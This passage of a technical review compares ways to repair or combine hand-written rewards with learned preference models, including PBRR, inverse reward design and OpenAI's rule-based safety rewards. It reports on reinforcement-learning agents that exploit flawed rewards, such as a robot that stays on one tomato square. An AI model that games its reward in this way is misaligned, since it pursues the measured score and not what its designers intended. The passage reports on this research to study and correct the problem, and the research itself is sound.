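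After two rounds of corrections, PBRR was well ahead of every baseline on three tasks and tied with learning a reward from scratch on the fourth, traffic. By the end of training, it matched or beat every baseline and outperformed the reference policy on all four tasks. It was also steadier on every task except insulin. On the tomato task, the performance of learning from scratch swung up and down as more preferences were added. After 1,800 comparisons, the reward learned from scratch favored every visit to a tomato square, not just the first, so the robot stayed on one tomato.

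These results came from three seeds. The researchers later ran six more, mostly for fewer rounds. With all nine seeds, PBRR was significantly better than every baseline in at least one round on every task except traffic. No baseline was significantly better than PBRR after the first round of preferences. "At least one round" is a lenient standard because each round is another chance to get a significant result.

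The labels and tuning also made the tests easier than real use would be. The pandemic task used 6,241 comparisons per round, far more than volunteers could label one pair at a time, although the pairs came from only 158 episodes. The researchers chose learning rates and network sizes for both PBRR and the baselines using comparisons that included episodes from a policy trained on the true reward. A designer who had such a policy would not need PBRR. On the tomato task, slightly noisier labels made no difference, but performance fell when noise halved the effective gap between trajectories, so that a pair previously labelled correctly 90% of the time was labelled correctly only 75% of the time.

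#### Which part of the method helps

Replacing the three-term loss with the ordinary one made PBRR less stable and lowered its average return on all four tasks. When the residual baselines used the three-term loss without PBRR's comparisons, they reached PBRR's efficiency only on traffic. So the loss and the comparisons both contribute on most tasks.

The two penalties are partly interchangeable. On the traffic and tomato tasks, PBRR did as well with either one as with both. Removing the penalty for correctly ranked pairs hurt performance more on the pandemic task, while removing the penalty for raising preferred trajectories hurt it more on the insulin task.

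### Why the residual method did better on robots

Cao and colleagues reported high success rates with the residual method on robot arms, but it performed poorly here. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the hand-written rewards for the robot arms were easier to repair because they already led to useful progress. An arm that moves towards the right object will produce informative comparisons even if its reward is incomplete, whereas a robot parked at a sprinkler won't.

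This can't be the whole explanation, because the residual method also reached 100% success when Cao and colleagues negated the distance reward, which then rewarded the arm for moving away from the object. How widespread the error is may matter more. A negated distance reward is wrong everywhere, so comparing almost any two clips at different distances from the object reveals the mistake. Because the sprinkler's reward is wrong in only one place, a comparison reveals the error clearly only if one trajectory goes there more than the other.

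The timing of the labels differed too. The robot experiments collected comparisons throughout training, starting while the arm's movements were still varied. In the reward-hacking tests, each round trained a policy for 100 or 150 iterations before any labels were collected, so the first policy had time to converge on the exploit.

The baseline also differed from the original method. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept the tanh limit on the correction but trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) instead, and they describe no rescaling of the hand-written reward. If an exploit gave more reward per step than the limited correction could remove, the baseline would have failed for that reason as well. The version of PBRR with the ordinary loss helps to check this, because it is in effect a residual method with better comparisons, and the paper mentions the tanh limit only for the baseline.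 That version still did worse than full PBRR.

### Two guarantees

The first theoretical result concerns regret, the shortfall in true return of the compared policies against the best possible policy, added up over rounds. In a variant of PBRR, regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than about $\sqrt{T}$. Quadrupling the number of rounds at most doubles the bound on total regret, so the bound on the average per round halves. With $d$ features and the other constants fixed, the bound for a task with known dynamics is of order

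$$C_1\, d\, \sqrt{T}$$

ignoring logarithms. This matches an earlier preference-learning algorithm up to the factor $C_1$, which is at least 1. The proof assumes that a trajectory's true return is a weighted sum of known features, that the weights and features have known limits, and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. A similar result covers unknown dynamics when the numbers of states and actions are finite.

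The variant keeps a list of policies that could still be optimal given the labels so far. It compares the current policy with the reference policy only if both are on the list and their difference is nearly as informative as that of the most informative pair on the list. Otherwise, it compares the most informative pair. $C_1$ sets how much less informative the current and reference policies' difference can be.

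Computing this list was intractable for the four main tasks, so the researchers set $C_1 = 0$ there, which turns the fallback off. The regret bound does not cover that version, which runs the reference policy in every round. If the reference policy is worse than the best one, each round adds the same shortfall, so regret grows in proportion to $T$ and no bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ can hold. That accumulated regret matters less in a simulator, where a bad episode harms nobody and only the final policy counts.

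The researchers tested the variant with the fallback on three small random problems with six states each. Over 50,000 rounds, regret grew more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$ in the second half of training. They had to use a much narrower confidence range than the theorem requires, because at the required width the algorithm would never have ruled out any policy.

The second guarantee does apply to $C_1 = 0$. If the trained policy is the same in two successive rounds, its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. The proof assumes noise-free labels that rank trajectories by the optimal advantage, Knox and colleagues' measure of how far each action falls short of the best one. It also assumes that people compare every pair of trajectories from the two policies, the repaired reward agrees with every label, the penalties fade to zero, and training finds the best policy for the repaired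 reward.

Under these assumptions, the trained policy makes no mistakes according to the repaired reward, so none of its trajectories can rank below a trajectory from the reference policy. The repaired reward agrees with the labels, so the same ranking holds under the true reward.

The experiments did not meet these conditions, since their labels were noisy, ranked trajectories by total reward, and covered only a sample of pairs. The result also doesn't show that the policy will stop changing. It guarantees only that the policy will match the reference policy, which is a weak guarantee if the reference policy is random.

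### When the reward is too low, and longer training

PBRR's loss works best when the hand-written reward's mistakes are scores that are too high. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that most known examples of reward hacking are of this kind, and cite *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), an analysis of imperfect rewards, for the point that these are the harmful errors. They call a reward overly optimistic if it is at least as high as the true reward at every step. Any bounded reward can meet this definition if a large enough constant is added to every step, which doesn't change how the reward ranks episodes of equal length. In practice, how well the loss works depends on whether the mistakes are concentrated in a few behaviours that score too high.

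The researchers also tried rewards meant to be too low. On the tomato task, they penalised visits to three of the nine tomatoes. PBRR still came close to the best possible return, but it needed more preferences. On traffic, they removed the reward for speed, and PBRR repaired the reward function with one round of comparisons. In the third test, they made the penalty for critical COVID-19 cases 20 times smaller. By their own definition, a smaller penalty makes the reward more generous, so PBRR's success there is weak evidence about rewards that are too low. The original insulin reward is a better test because it penalises good but expensive care, and PBRR beat every baseline on it.

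PBRR needs a starting reward that contains some useful information. When the researchers replaced the tomato reward with a randomly initialised neural network, PBRR did not reach near-optimal returns. They suggest learning a reward from scratch in such cases.

A repaired reward may also fail when a policy trains on it for longer than policies did during the repair. New policies trained on the repaired rewards with different seeds did nearly as well as possible on the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks. Longer training did no harm on traffic and improved the pandemic policy, but performance on insulin eventually declined, probably because the extra training led to behaviour that no comparison had covered. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training the final policy for the same number of steps as the policies used during the repair. A developer who needs longer training should collect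 more comparisons from the later policies.

### Correcting actions instead of the reward

A labeller who can see what the system should have done can give more information than a preference. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards*, present a method called ICoPro that uses this information. The labeller watches a short stretch of behaviour, picks a moment where the agent chose badly and names a better action. ICoPro does not learn a correction to the reward. It adjusts $Q(s,a)$, the agent's estimate of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$, with the loss

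$$\max_a \big[\,Q(s,a) + m(a)\,\big] - Q(s, a_L)$$

where $a_L$ is the labeller's action, and $m(a)$ is 0 for that action and a fixed margin for every other. Suppose a driving agent estimates 5 for speeding up and 2 for braking, the labeller chooses braking, and the margin is 1. The loss is then 4, and it reaches zero once braking leads every alternative by at least 1.

The agent also trains on the hand-written reward in the usual way, which spreads the effect of each correction to earlier states. To reduce the labelling needed, it treats its own recent best actions as extra labels wherever the labeller gave none.

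ICoPro's corrections never enter the reward, so they can't add to the weight of a component in it. In this respect ICoPro resembles action biasing, which Knox and Stone found effective. But the hand-written reward keeps its faults, so the margin loss has to keep counteracting them, and there is no repaired reward for training another policy.

Jiang and colleagues labelled at most 1% of the agent's steps. In the Atari game Boxing, their method, ICoPro, averaged 61.5 points with the larger of two label budgets, compared with 66.1 for the simulated labeller. Training on the hand-written reward alone gave 2.0, and imitating the corrections alone gave at most 25.0. ICoPro still performed well when fewer than a quarter of the corrections were random.

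The team also used human labellers, who gave fewer than 500 corrections per task. In the submarine game Seaquest, the hand-written reward did not properly reward rescuing divers. The agent trained with human corrections rescued an average of 3.2 divers per game. The simulated labeller, which had trained on the hand-written reward for far longer, rescued 1.9. On a motorway task, the agent trained with human corrections crashed in 22% of episodes, compared with 41% for an agent that only imitated the corrections.

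ICoPro has no theoretical guarantee yet. It also requires a finite list of actions, so it could not currently choose the continuous insulin doses in the diabetes task. Its labellers must be able to name a better action at a given moment, whereas PBRR only needs them to judge which outcome was better. That judgement may be all people can give when each action sets one week's lockdown rule in a long epidemic.

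## Treating the hand-written reward as evidence

PBRR and the residual method both add a learned correction to the hand-written reward. Another approach treats the formula and the preferences as two pieces of evidence about one true reward $r$. It asks which $r$ would explain both why the designer wrote the formula $h$ and why people made their choices $D$. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(r \mid h, D) \propto p(r)\; p(h \mid r)\; p(D \mid r)$$

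Here $p(h \mid r)$ is the probability that a designer would write $h$ if $r$ were the true reward, and $p(D \mid r)$ is the usual Bradley–Terry probability of the choices. Because the method multiplies these probabilities instead of adding rewards, if the formula and the choices both suggest that passing a check is worth 1, the best estimate stays at 1 and becomes more certain.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses the same form for the probability of a labeller's choice and the probability of a designer's choice. A person picks an option with probability proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the true reward of the behaviour the option leads to and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks good options. A labeller picks one of two clips, which gives the Bradley–Terry model when $\beta = 1$. A designer picks one of all the formulas they might have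 written, and each formula leads to the behaviour of a robot that optimises it.

### What a formula is evidence about

This view of formulas comes from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, writes a reward that sends a robot to a target and favours dirt paths over grass. None of her test maps contains lava, so she doesn't think to penalise it, and a robot that follows the formula literally may later drive through some. But a formula with a lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour on her maps. Her formula is therefore evidence only about good behaviour in the places she had in mind, and is no evidence that lava is harmless.

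For a training environment $M$, the probability that the designer writes $h$ is

$$P(h \mid r, M) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(h, M)}}{\sum_{h'} e^{\beta\, r(h', M)}}$$

where $r(h, M)$ is the average true return of a robot that optimises $h$ in $M$, and the sum covers every formula the designer could have written. Each term in the sum requires solving a planning problem, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. In one version, the robot works out how it would behave under $h$ on the training maps, pretends that an expert demonstrated this behaviour $\beta$ times, and infers a reward from the demonstrations. More trust in the designer means more pretend demonstrations. For a language model, finding out what a single alternative formula leads to could take a whole reinforcement learning run.

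The result is a range of plausible rewards. In gridworld tests, the robot took a sample of these rewards and planned for the worst of them at each step. It reliably avoided lava when it could recognise terrain types directly. It did worse when the formula relied on a classifier trained only on familiar terrain, which sometimes mistook lava for the target. A drawback of this caution is that the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

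The researchers supplied the formulas in those tests. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, recruited 30 people to write formulas for a gridworld and 60 for a simulated robot arm. Participants either tuned one formula to work in every training environment or wrote a separate formula for each, which the method combined by multiplying likelihoods. Separate formulas took 51% less time on average and led to 70% less regret in new environments. The participants were reproducing a path they had been shown, which is easier than deciding what the robot should do. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, instead asked the designer to choose between candidate formulas. Their method did substantially better in test environments than the original inverse reward design method.

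### An example with two hypotheses

Suppose passing the check is worth either 1 or 3, and both values are equally likely at first. The designer can choose a weight of 1 or 3 and writes 3. Three people then compare responses A and B from the earlier sections. One picks A, which passes, and two pick B, which fails but is better written.

The strength of the designer's 3 as evidence depends on the designer's test cases. If each test compared a passing response with an equally well-written failing one, the passing response would have scored higher with either weight. The designer would then have had no reason to prefer one weight, so the chance of writing 3 would be 50% under both hypotheses.

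Now suppose the test was a pair in which the failing response was better written by 2 points. A weight of 3 selects the passing response and a weight of 1 selects the failing one. Selecting the passing response gains a point if passing is worth 3 and loses a point if it is worth 1. With $\beta = 1$, the designer writes 3 with probability 0.73 if passing is worth 3 and 0.27 if it is worth 1.

| | Passing is worth 1 | Passing is worth 3 |
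| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the three people's choices | 0.140 | 0.020 |
| Probability of writing 3, tests of equal quality | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of writing 3, test with a trade-off | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Final probability, tests of equal quality | 87% | 13% |
| Final probability, test with a trade-off | 72% | 28% |

The average weight on passing is 1.25 after the uninformative tests and 1.56 after the informative one. If the learned model's own weight were 1, simple addition would give 4, which is more than either hypothesis allows.

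This protection depends on using the right likelihood for the formula. A simpler likelihood, which treats the weights in both rewards as equally noisy measurements of the true weights, makes their average the best estimate, but averaging $x$ and $x + q$ double counts passing just as adding them does. It treats the formula's zero weight on quality as evidence that quality is worthless, when the designer left quality out because no program could measure it. Inverse Reward Design avoids this error if its set of possible formulas contains only ones the designer could have written.

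### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the two likelihoods is correct only if the sources are independent given the true reward, an assumption that both Jeon and colleagues and Ratner and colleagues state. Without it, the exact expression is

$$p(h, D \mid r) = p(h \mid r)\; p(D \mid r, h)$$

The last term simplifies to $p(D \mid r)$ only if the formula would not help someone who already knew the true reward to predict the labellers' choices. This condition fails if the labellers saw the formula's score. Showing them the score is an easy mistake to make. In the window-opening experiment of Cao and colleagues, the volunteers saw each clip's total true reward on screen.

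In the example, the probability that passing is worth 3 is 73% given only the formula and the trade-off test. Suppose five labellers now see that A scores 3 and B scores 0, and all of them pick A because its score is higher. Their choices add no information, so the probability should stay at 73%. Multiplying in the choices as independent evidence raises it to 98.8%, and raises the average weight on passing from 2.5 to almost 3. The double count makes the estimate overconfident and pulls it towards the formula, but unlike simple addition, it can't push the weight above 3.

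Hiding the score from the labellers doesn't remove every dependence between their labels and the formula. A designer who overrates speed may give it too much weight in the formula and then tell the labellers to look for it. Both sources then contain the same mistake, and their agreement looks like confirmation.

Engineers who combine sensor readings have the same problem. When one data stream already includes measurements from another, treating the two as independent gives overconfident estimates, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). It can also make predictions worse. In simulations for *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation* (2021), combining two highly correlated classifiers as if they were independent gave worse predictions than using either one alone.

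The textbook's remedy for unknown correlations is covariance intersection, which for Gaussian estimates means raising the two likelihoods to powers that add up to 1. With powers of one half, the 98.8% falls to 90%. This is still too high because the five labellers also duplicate one another, and covariance intersection protects only against overlap between two sources that are each sound on their own. The method also wastes information when the sources are independent. If the labels have not been collected yet, it is better to hide the score from the labellers, or to show it to a random half of them and measure how much it influences their labels.

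Repeated evidence does no harm if each piece is used only to rule rewards out, since ruling out the same reward twice changes nothing. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this approach with a robot arm that must balance efficiency against its distance from a table and a person. They start with 1,371 possible weightings. A formula that works in two training environments eliminates many of them, and one improved trajectory and one comparison eliminate more. Every remaining weighting also gives the right path in two new environments. But a single wrong answer can permanently eliminate the true reward.

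### Addition against a Gaussian prior

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) compared adding a specified reward to an inferred one with a Bayesian way of combining them. The robot learns from the state of a room that a person has been using. If a vase in the middle of the room is still intact, the person probably took care not to break it. The robot infers a reward from such clues and combines it with a specified reward, such as one for reaching a purple door.

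The additive method infers a reward using a Gaussian prior centred on zero, then adds the specified reward to it. The Bayesian method centres the prior on the specified reward and uses the inferred reward as the total. This kind of prior also leads to the penalised residual described earlier. The researchers varied the width of the prior in three gridworlds and measured how much of the best possible true reward the robot earned. The two methods performed very similarly, with some evidence that the additive method was slightly more robust to the choice of width.

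This is weak evidence that addition is safe when rewards overlap. The inferred reward was mostly about side effects, such as broken vases and a broken toy train, while the specified reward was about reaching a door, so there was little to count twice. The rewards did overlap in one version of a battery task, where both favoured keeping the train running, but it is unclear whether the comparison used that version. The robot also knew exactly how its small world worked, and nobody compared behaviours.

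Shah and colleagues also doubt that their Bayesian method is principled. A prior centred on the specified reward implies that the person's own reward, as reflected in the room, is probably close to it. But people usually give a robot a task because they want something in the room to change, so the two rewards should differ in predictable ways. Lowering the prior's confidence in the specified reward doesn't solve this, because the robot might then ignore its task.

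### When the two rewards conflict

Multiplying likelihoods can also give a badly wrong answer when one source is mistaken. Suppose the estimated weight of a component is 0 from one source and 3 from the other, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. Their product is centred on 1.5, a value that is nearly impossible under either source, yet its standard deviation is only 0.2, so the combined estimate is more confident than either one alone.

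Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, argue that conflict should make the robot less certain. They want a range of rewards that lets the robot act where the sources agree and keep its options open where they don't, so that it can ask. They set four requirements:

- If each feature's weight might be wrong in one source but right in the other, the range should include every way of picking weights feature by feature.
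- It should include trade-offs between those implied by the two sources.
- If both rewards lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the range should lead to it too.
- The behaviours favoured by the two sources should appear about equally often.

Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) mixes behaviours instead of weights. It picks a random proportion, simulates that share of trajectories with a policy trained on the first reward and the rest with one trained on the second, and finds a single reward that explains the whole mixture. Repeating this produces a range of rewards. A policy trained on any of them behaves, on average, like a mixture of the two original policies, so its true return can't be lower than that of the worse one. A variant, MIRD-IF, also simulates behaviour for every reward that can be formed by taking each feature's weight from one of the two sources.

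| Requirement | Simple addition | Gaussian | MIRD | MIRD-IF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature-by-feature combinations | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Intermediate trade-offs | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keeps behaviour the sources agree on | Only if they agree on all of it | No | Yes, even for single features | Only if all combinations of weights agree |
| Balance between the two behaviours | No | No | Yes | Yes |

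Simple addition does poorly because it produces one reward with no uncertainty. In a cooking gridworld, one source rewarded toast with a weight of 1 and the other rewarded cake with weights from 0.01 to 0.7. The robot should have made dough, which it needs for both, and then stopped. When it used the sum of the two rewards, it always made toast. It was best at stopping at dough when it used MIRD or MIRD-IF, although it sometimes did nothing.

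The Gaussian method treats the two sources as noisy readings of the true weights, and its estimates can be too uncertain. In another test, both sources gave cake a positive weight, 1 in one and about 0.1 in the other. The Gaussian estimate had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which leaves a 22% chance that cake is bad, so the robot didn't bake one. The robot baked the cake with every other method.

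The cake test comes closest to testing double counting, since both sources reward cake. The sum gives cake a weight of 1.1, but neither source rewards anything else appreciably, so the extra weight has no other goal to override. A test of double counting would need a second goal that competes with cake. The experiments were also small, with five seeds in a single gridworld. In addition, MIRD has to solve a new inference problem for every reward it samples.

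### Larger experiments

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, in ten environments. They trained a separate neural reward model on each kind, then combined the six models, either by plain averaging or by giving more weight to models with less uncertain predictions.

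On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the combination matched the best single kind of feedback. On Walker2d, a walking task, it did no better than the average single kind of feedback, and sometimes did worse. Preliminary tests suggested that a chosen subset of the six would work better than all of them together. None of the six sources was a hand-written formula, and the team averaged rewards instead of multiplying likelihoods. The evidence for Bayesian combination of a formula with other feedback therefore still comes from gridworlds and one worked example with a robot arm.

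## Fitting the hand-written weights around a fixed learned model

The residual method holds the hand-written reward fixed and trains a network to correct it. A developer who already has a usable reward model can do the reverse by freezing the learned model and fitting only the weights of the hand-written features, so that the total reward ranks responses correctly. That leaves perhaps twenty numbers to fit instead of a whole network. The two-coefficient regression used to check for overlap is a small version of the same idea.

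*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest published example, a system OpenAI built to make its chatbots refuse unsafe requests politely without refusing harmless ones. OpenAI already had a reward model trained on comparisons that labellers judged only for helpfulness, and none of the prompts asked for anything unsafe. This avoided much of the overlap with the safety rules before any fitting began. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used the method since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini.

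### Turning a written policy into features

OpenAI's example policy sorts requests into three types. A request for criminal advice should get a hard refusal, in which the model briefly apologizes and says it can't help. Someone who mentions wanting to harm themselves should get a soft refusal, which acknowledges their feelings and encourages them to seek help. The model should comply with everything else, including borderline requests such as classifying a hateful text.

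The rules use 21 propositions, yes-or-no statements about a response such as "it contains a short apology", "it judges the user" or "it answers the request in full". A language model called the grader reads the prompt and the response, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes a feature. The researchers labelled 518 responses by hand to tune the grader's instructions. The largest grader then got 93.6% of propositions right on average, and the smallest got 43.8%.

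Each response also gets five class features, which are the probabilities that it is ideal, acceptable but imperfect in style, unacceptable, or illogical, or that it contains disallowed content. To compute them, the researchers multiplied the probabilities of the relevant propositions and rescaled the five results to sum to 1. This brings the total to 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance.

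For a prompt $p$ and response $c$, the total reward is

$$R_{\text{total}}(p, c) = R_{\text{learned}}(p, c) + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(p, c)$$

where $\phi_i$ is a feature and $w_i$ its weight. The form is the same as in simple addition, but the weights come from a fit that includes $R_{\text{learned}}$.

### Ranked responses and the hinge loss

Fitting the weights requires responses whose ranking is already known. Mu and colleagues generated four responses for each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the model should refuse, they prompted a language model for one ideal refusal, two refusals with random faults such as a judgmental tone, and one response with the forbidden content. The written policy determines the ranking, so nobody has to compare the responses.

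The weights then minimise the average hinge loss over all pairs in which the policy ranks $c_a$ above $c_b$:

$$L(w) = \text{average of } \max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(p, c_b) - R_{\text{total}}(p, c_a)\big)$$

The loss for a pair is zero if the better response scores at least 1 point, the margin, above the worse one. Otherwise, the loss equals the shortfall. If the policy ranks an ideal refusal above a judgmental one, and a judgmental one above forbidden content, then zero loss on both pairs means the ideal refusal scores at least 2 points above the forbidden content.

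The fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per response type were enough for a low error rate. A developer can therefore repeat the fit whenever the reward model changes.

### Why this limits double counting

Suppose there is one pair and one feature, which equals 1 for the better response and 0 for the worse one. If the learned model scores the better response $d$ higher than the worse one, the smallest weight that brings the loss to zero is $1 - d$, or 0 if $d$ is already 1 or more.

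| Lead in the learned reward | Smallest weight with zero loss | Total lead after the fit | Total lead after adding a fixed weight of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.7 | 1.7 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

If the learned model already scores the better response higher by 1, the rule doesn't need to add anything. If the model scores it lower by 0.7, the rule has to add 1.7 to reach the same margin. A fixed weight of 1 is too small in the first row and counts the component twice in the fourth.

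The hinge loss matters here because the policy's rankings are unanimous. A cross-entropy loss fitted to the same rankings would keep widening the score margins by adding weight to rules that the learned model already accounted for.

A zero loss doesn't rule out excess weight, since a weight of 5 also gives zero loss in every row of the table. To limit this, Mu and colleagues used weight decay, which pulls all the weights towards zero during fitting, and chose the strongest setting that didn't raise the error rate on held-out prompts. This matches OpenAI's stated aim for the rules, which is to enforce the safety preferences while changing the total reward no more than necessary.

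#### One weight for many prompts

The protection is weaker when the same weight applies to many prompts. Suppose the learned model scores the better response 1 point higher than the other on one prompt and 0.7 points lower on another. A weight of 1.7 puts the better response ahead by 1 on the second prompt, but it also raises the lead on the first to 2.7, compared with 2 under a fixed weight of 1.

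Helpfulness is the component most likely to have been counted twice. For requests that the model should answer, one feature is the probability that the response is complete and accurate, which is close to what the learned model scores. If the learned model underrates full answers on a few prompts, the weight needed to correct this also applies to all the prompts where it already rates them highly. The largest grader's accuracy was also lowest on this proposition, at 82.9%. Mu and colleagues report how well the total reward ranks responses but not the fitted weights, so readers can't tell how much helpfulness was counted twice.

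### What a good fit leaves open

The hinge loss sets a minimum gap but no maximum. In the last row of the table, the learned model gives the component 1.6 when 1 would be enough, and the fit does not correct the excess. The two-coefficient regression would have found a weight of −0.6.

The margin can also be too large. People prefer response B, which fails the check but is better written, to response A only 57% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.3. A hinge loss requires a gap of 1 anyway. If the check is the only feature available, its fitted weight is −0.7, so passing is worth 0.3 instead of 1. The hinge therefore suits clear-cut rankings, such as an ideal refusal over instructions for a bomb, better than close calls. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) varies the margin between pairs, using judgements about which of two preferences is stronger. However,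 the margin is still only a minimum, so it doesn't correct gaps that are too wide.

If the written policy instead always ranks passing code above failing code, A has to lead B by 1 and the fitted weight is 1.3. Passing is then worth 2.3 in total, more than twice the value labellers give it. This still counts as a correct fit, because the weight is fitted only to the policy. Fitting keeps the weight no larger than the policy's rankings require, but it doesn't test whether people would agree with those rankings.

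The fit also doesn't determine which feature gets the weight. Suppose every ideal refusal in the data has both an apology and a statement that the model can't help, the worse responses have neither, and the rules must add 1.7. Putting all the weight on the apology, all on the statement, or 0.85 on each fits equally well. But a response that apologises and then provides the forbidden content would get 1.7, 0 or 0.85 from these rules, respectively. Weight decay favours the even split, and further examples with only one of the two features would resolve the ambiguity. The class features add to the ambiguity because they are built from the same propositions.

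A fitted weight can have the wrong sign. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) fitted weights for 89 written criteria to rankings that language models had made using Anthropic's published constitution for its model Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the weights fitted to the rankings by Google's Gemma 3 rewarded it. To prevent this, they required weights of zero or more for desirable behaviours and zero or less for undesirable ones. Their total included no separate learned model, so a weight with the wrong sign could only be a mistake. When the total includes a learned model, a negative weight on a desirable behaviour may be correcting for that model overrating it, and a sign constraint would block the correction.

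Finally, the developer fits the weights before reinforcement learning, on responses that a prompted model wrote. If refusals outscore those synthetic forbidden answers by only 2 points, and training teaches the policy to write forbidden answers that the learned model scores 4 points higher, the new answers will outscore refusals. Mu and colleagues checked the total reward on held-out prompts. With the largest grader, a flawed response outranked the ideal one in 0.3% of comparisons for hard refusals, 0.5% for soft refusals and 1.5% for compliance. These figures are probably optimistic, because the held-out responses came from the same process, which kept a response only if filters, including the grader's own propositions, confirmed its intended traits.

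### Results

The researchers trained three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. The first used only the helpfulness data. The second added safety comparisons from experienced human labellers, and the third used the rules with the helpfulness-only reward model. Members of the team then judged responses to 283 requests that the model should answer and 70 that it should refuse, without knowing which version had written them. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two rates, so it is high only if both rates are high.

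| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Fitted rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules clearly beat the human safety data on F1. They beat helpfulness alone by 1.3, which is not much larger than the standard errors of the two scores, 0.7 and 0.8. The safety gain is clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from real chatbot conversations. Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, classified 95.2% of responses as safe with the rules, 85.7% with helpfulness alone and 98.8% with human safety data. Scores on four general capability tests were similar for all three.

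The first human-data baseline refused every safe request in the test set, because only a third of the labelled examples for safe requests included a refusal labelled as a bad answer. The researchers added such refusals to the rest and trained again. A similar gap in the examples matters less with rules, because they penalise a needless refusal whenever the policy produces one during training.

#### Adding rules to an over-cautious model

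The human labellers had followed the same policy that the rules encode. A reward model trained on their comparisons therefore overlaps with the rules far more than the helpfulness-only model does, which makes it a more relevant test of double counting. The researchers added rules to it in an experiment with a smaller policy, scored automatically with the grader's propositions on new prompts. (The paper's table of raw results appears to swap two column headings in most rows. The figures here follow its text.)

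Adding the rules raised the share of safe requests that the model answered from 75.3% to 91.7%. The share of responses without disallowed content fell from 99.3% to 96.2%, and the share of hard refusals in the ideal style fell from 93.8% to 83.5%. If the main effect had been to count safety twice, the model should have become more cautious, but it became less cautious.

The same happened with a reward model trained on outdated safety data. The share of safe requests answered rose from 80.1% to 90.8%, safety improved slightly, and refusals in the ideal style went from 0% to 75.2%.

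This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that fitting the weights caused the drop in refusals. The rules also reward answering safe requests, so adding them with hand-picked weights might have reduced refusals too. The researchers did not try that with either over-cautious model.

### Hand-set against fitted weights

They did try simple addition with the helpfulness-only model, using hand-set weights that they did not adjust to the learned model. The first version used only the five class features, with weights of 1 for ideal, 1/3 for acceptable, −1/3 for unacceptable and for illogical, and −1 for disallowed content. The second multiplied these weights by 10. The next table compares both versions with the fitted weights and two ablations, all with the smaller policy and automatic scoring.

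| Reward on safety-related prompts | Without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Hard refusals in ideal style | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned model and fitted rules | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% | 94.1 |
| Learned model and hand-set rules | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% | 93.1 |
| Learned model and hand-set rules, times 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% | 92.9 |
| Fitted rules alone | 94.1% | 91.3% | 74.4% | 92.7 |
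| Learned model alone | 89.2% | 95.6% | 0% | 92.3 |

Fitted weights led to fewer needless refusals but less safe responses than hand-set weights. The F1 scores differ by about as much as their standard errors of 0.8 or 0.9, so it is uncertain whether fitting is better overall. The problem with choosing a scale by hand is clearer. At the original scale, the rules were too weak for the model to learn the refusal style, as the style column shows, and at ten times that scale the model refused more safe requests.

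This is a rare direct comparison between simple addition and weights fitted around the learned model, but it is weak evidence about double counting. The learned model was trained without any unsafe requests, so it could duplicate little of the hand-written rewards except helpfulness. The fitted version also used 18 to 23 features instead of five, which may explain some of its advantage. The fourth row suggests that the learned score mattered little on these prompts, since dropping it lowered F1 by only 1.4 points.

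Unlike hand-set weights, fitted weights also account for an indecisive grader. If the grader's probability of "yes" averages 0.7 for responses that satisfy a rule and 0.2 for those that don't, a weight of 1 is worth only 0.5 in practice. Fan, Wu and colleagues call this difference the reward gain in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026). With the small open model Mistral-7B as the grader, the gain averaged 0.71 across criteria with a standard deviation of 0.35, so criteria with equal weights had quite unequal influence.

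Fan and colleagues also reused the hinge loss to train a small network that assigns a weight to each criterion. They measured how often the total put a whole group of responses in the correct order. The learned weights beat equal weights in nine of ten settings, while the benchmark's official weights beat them in only four, even though the official weights define the correct order. The learned weights need labelled data, and the researchers warn that they overfit easily. The totals included no learned reward model, so these results concern the choice of weights, not overlap with preferences.

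### What has changed since

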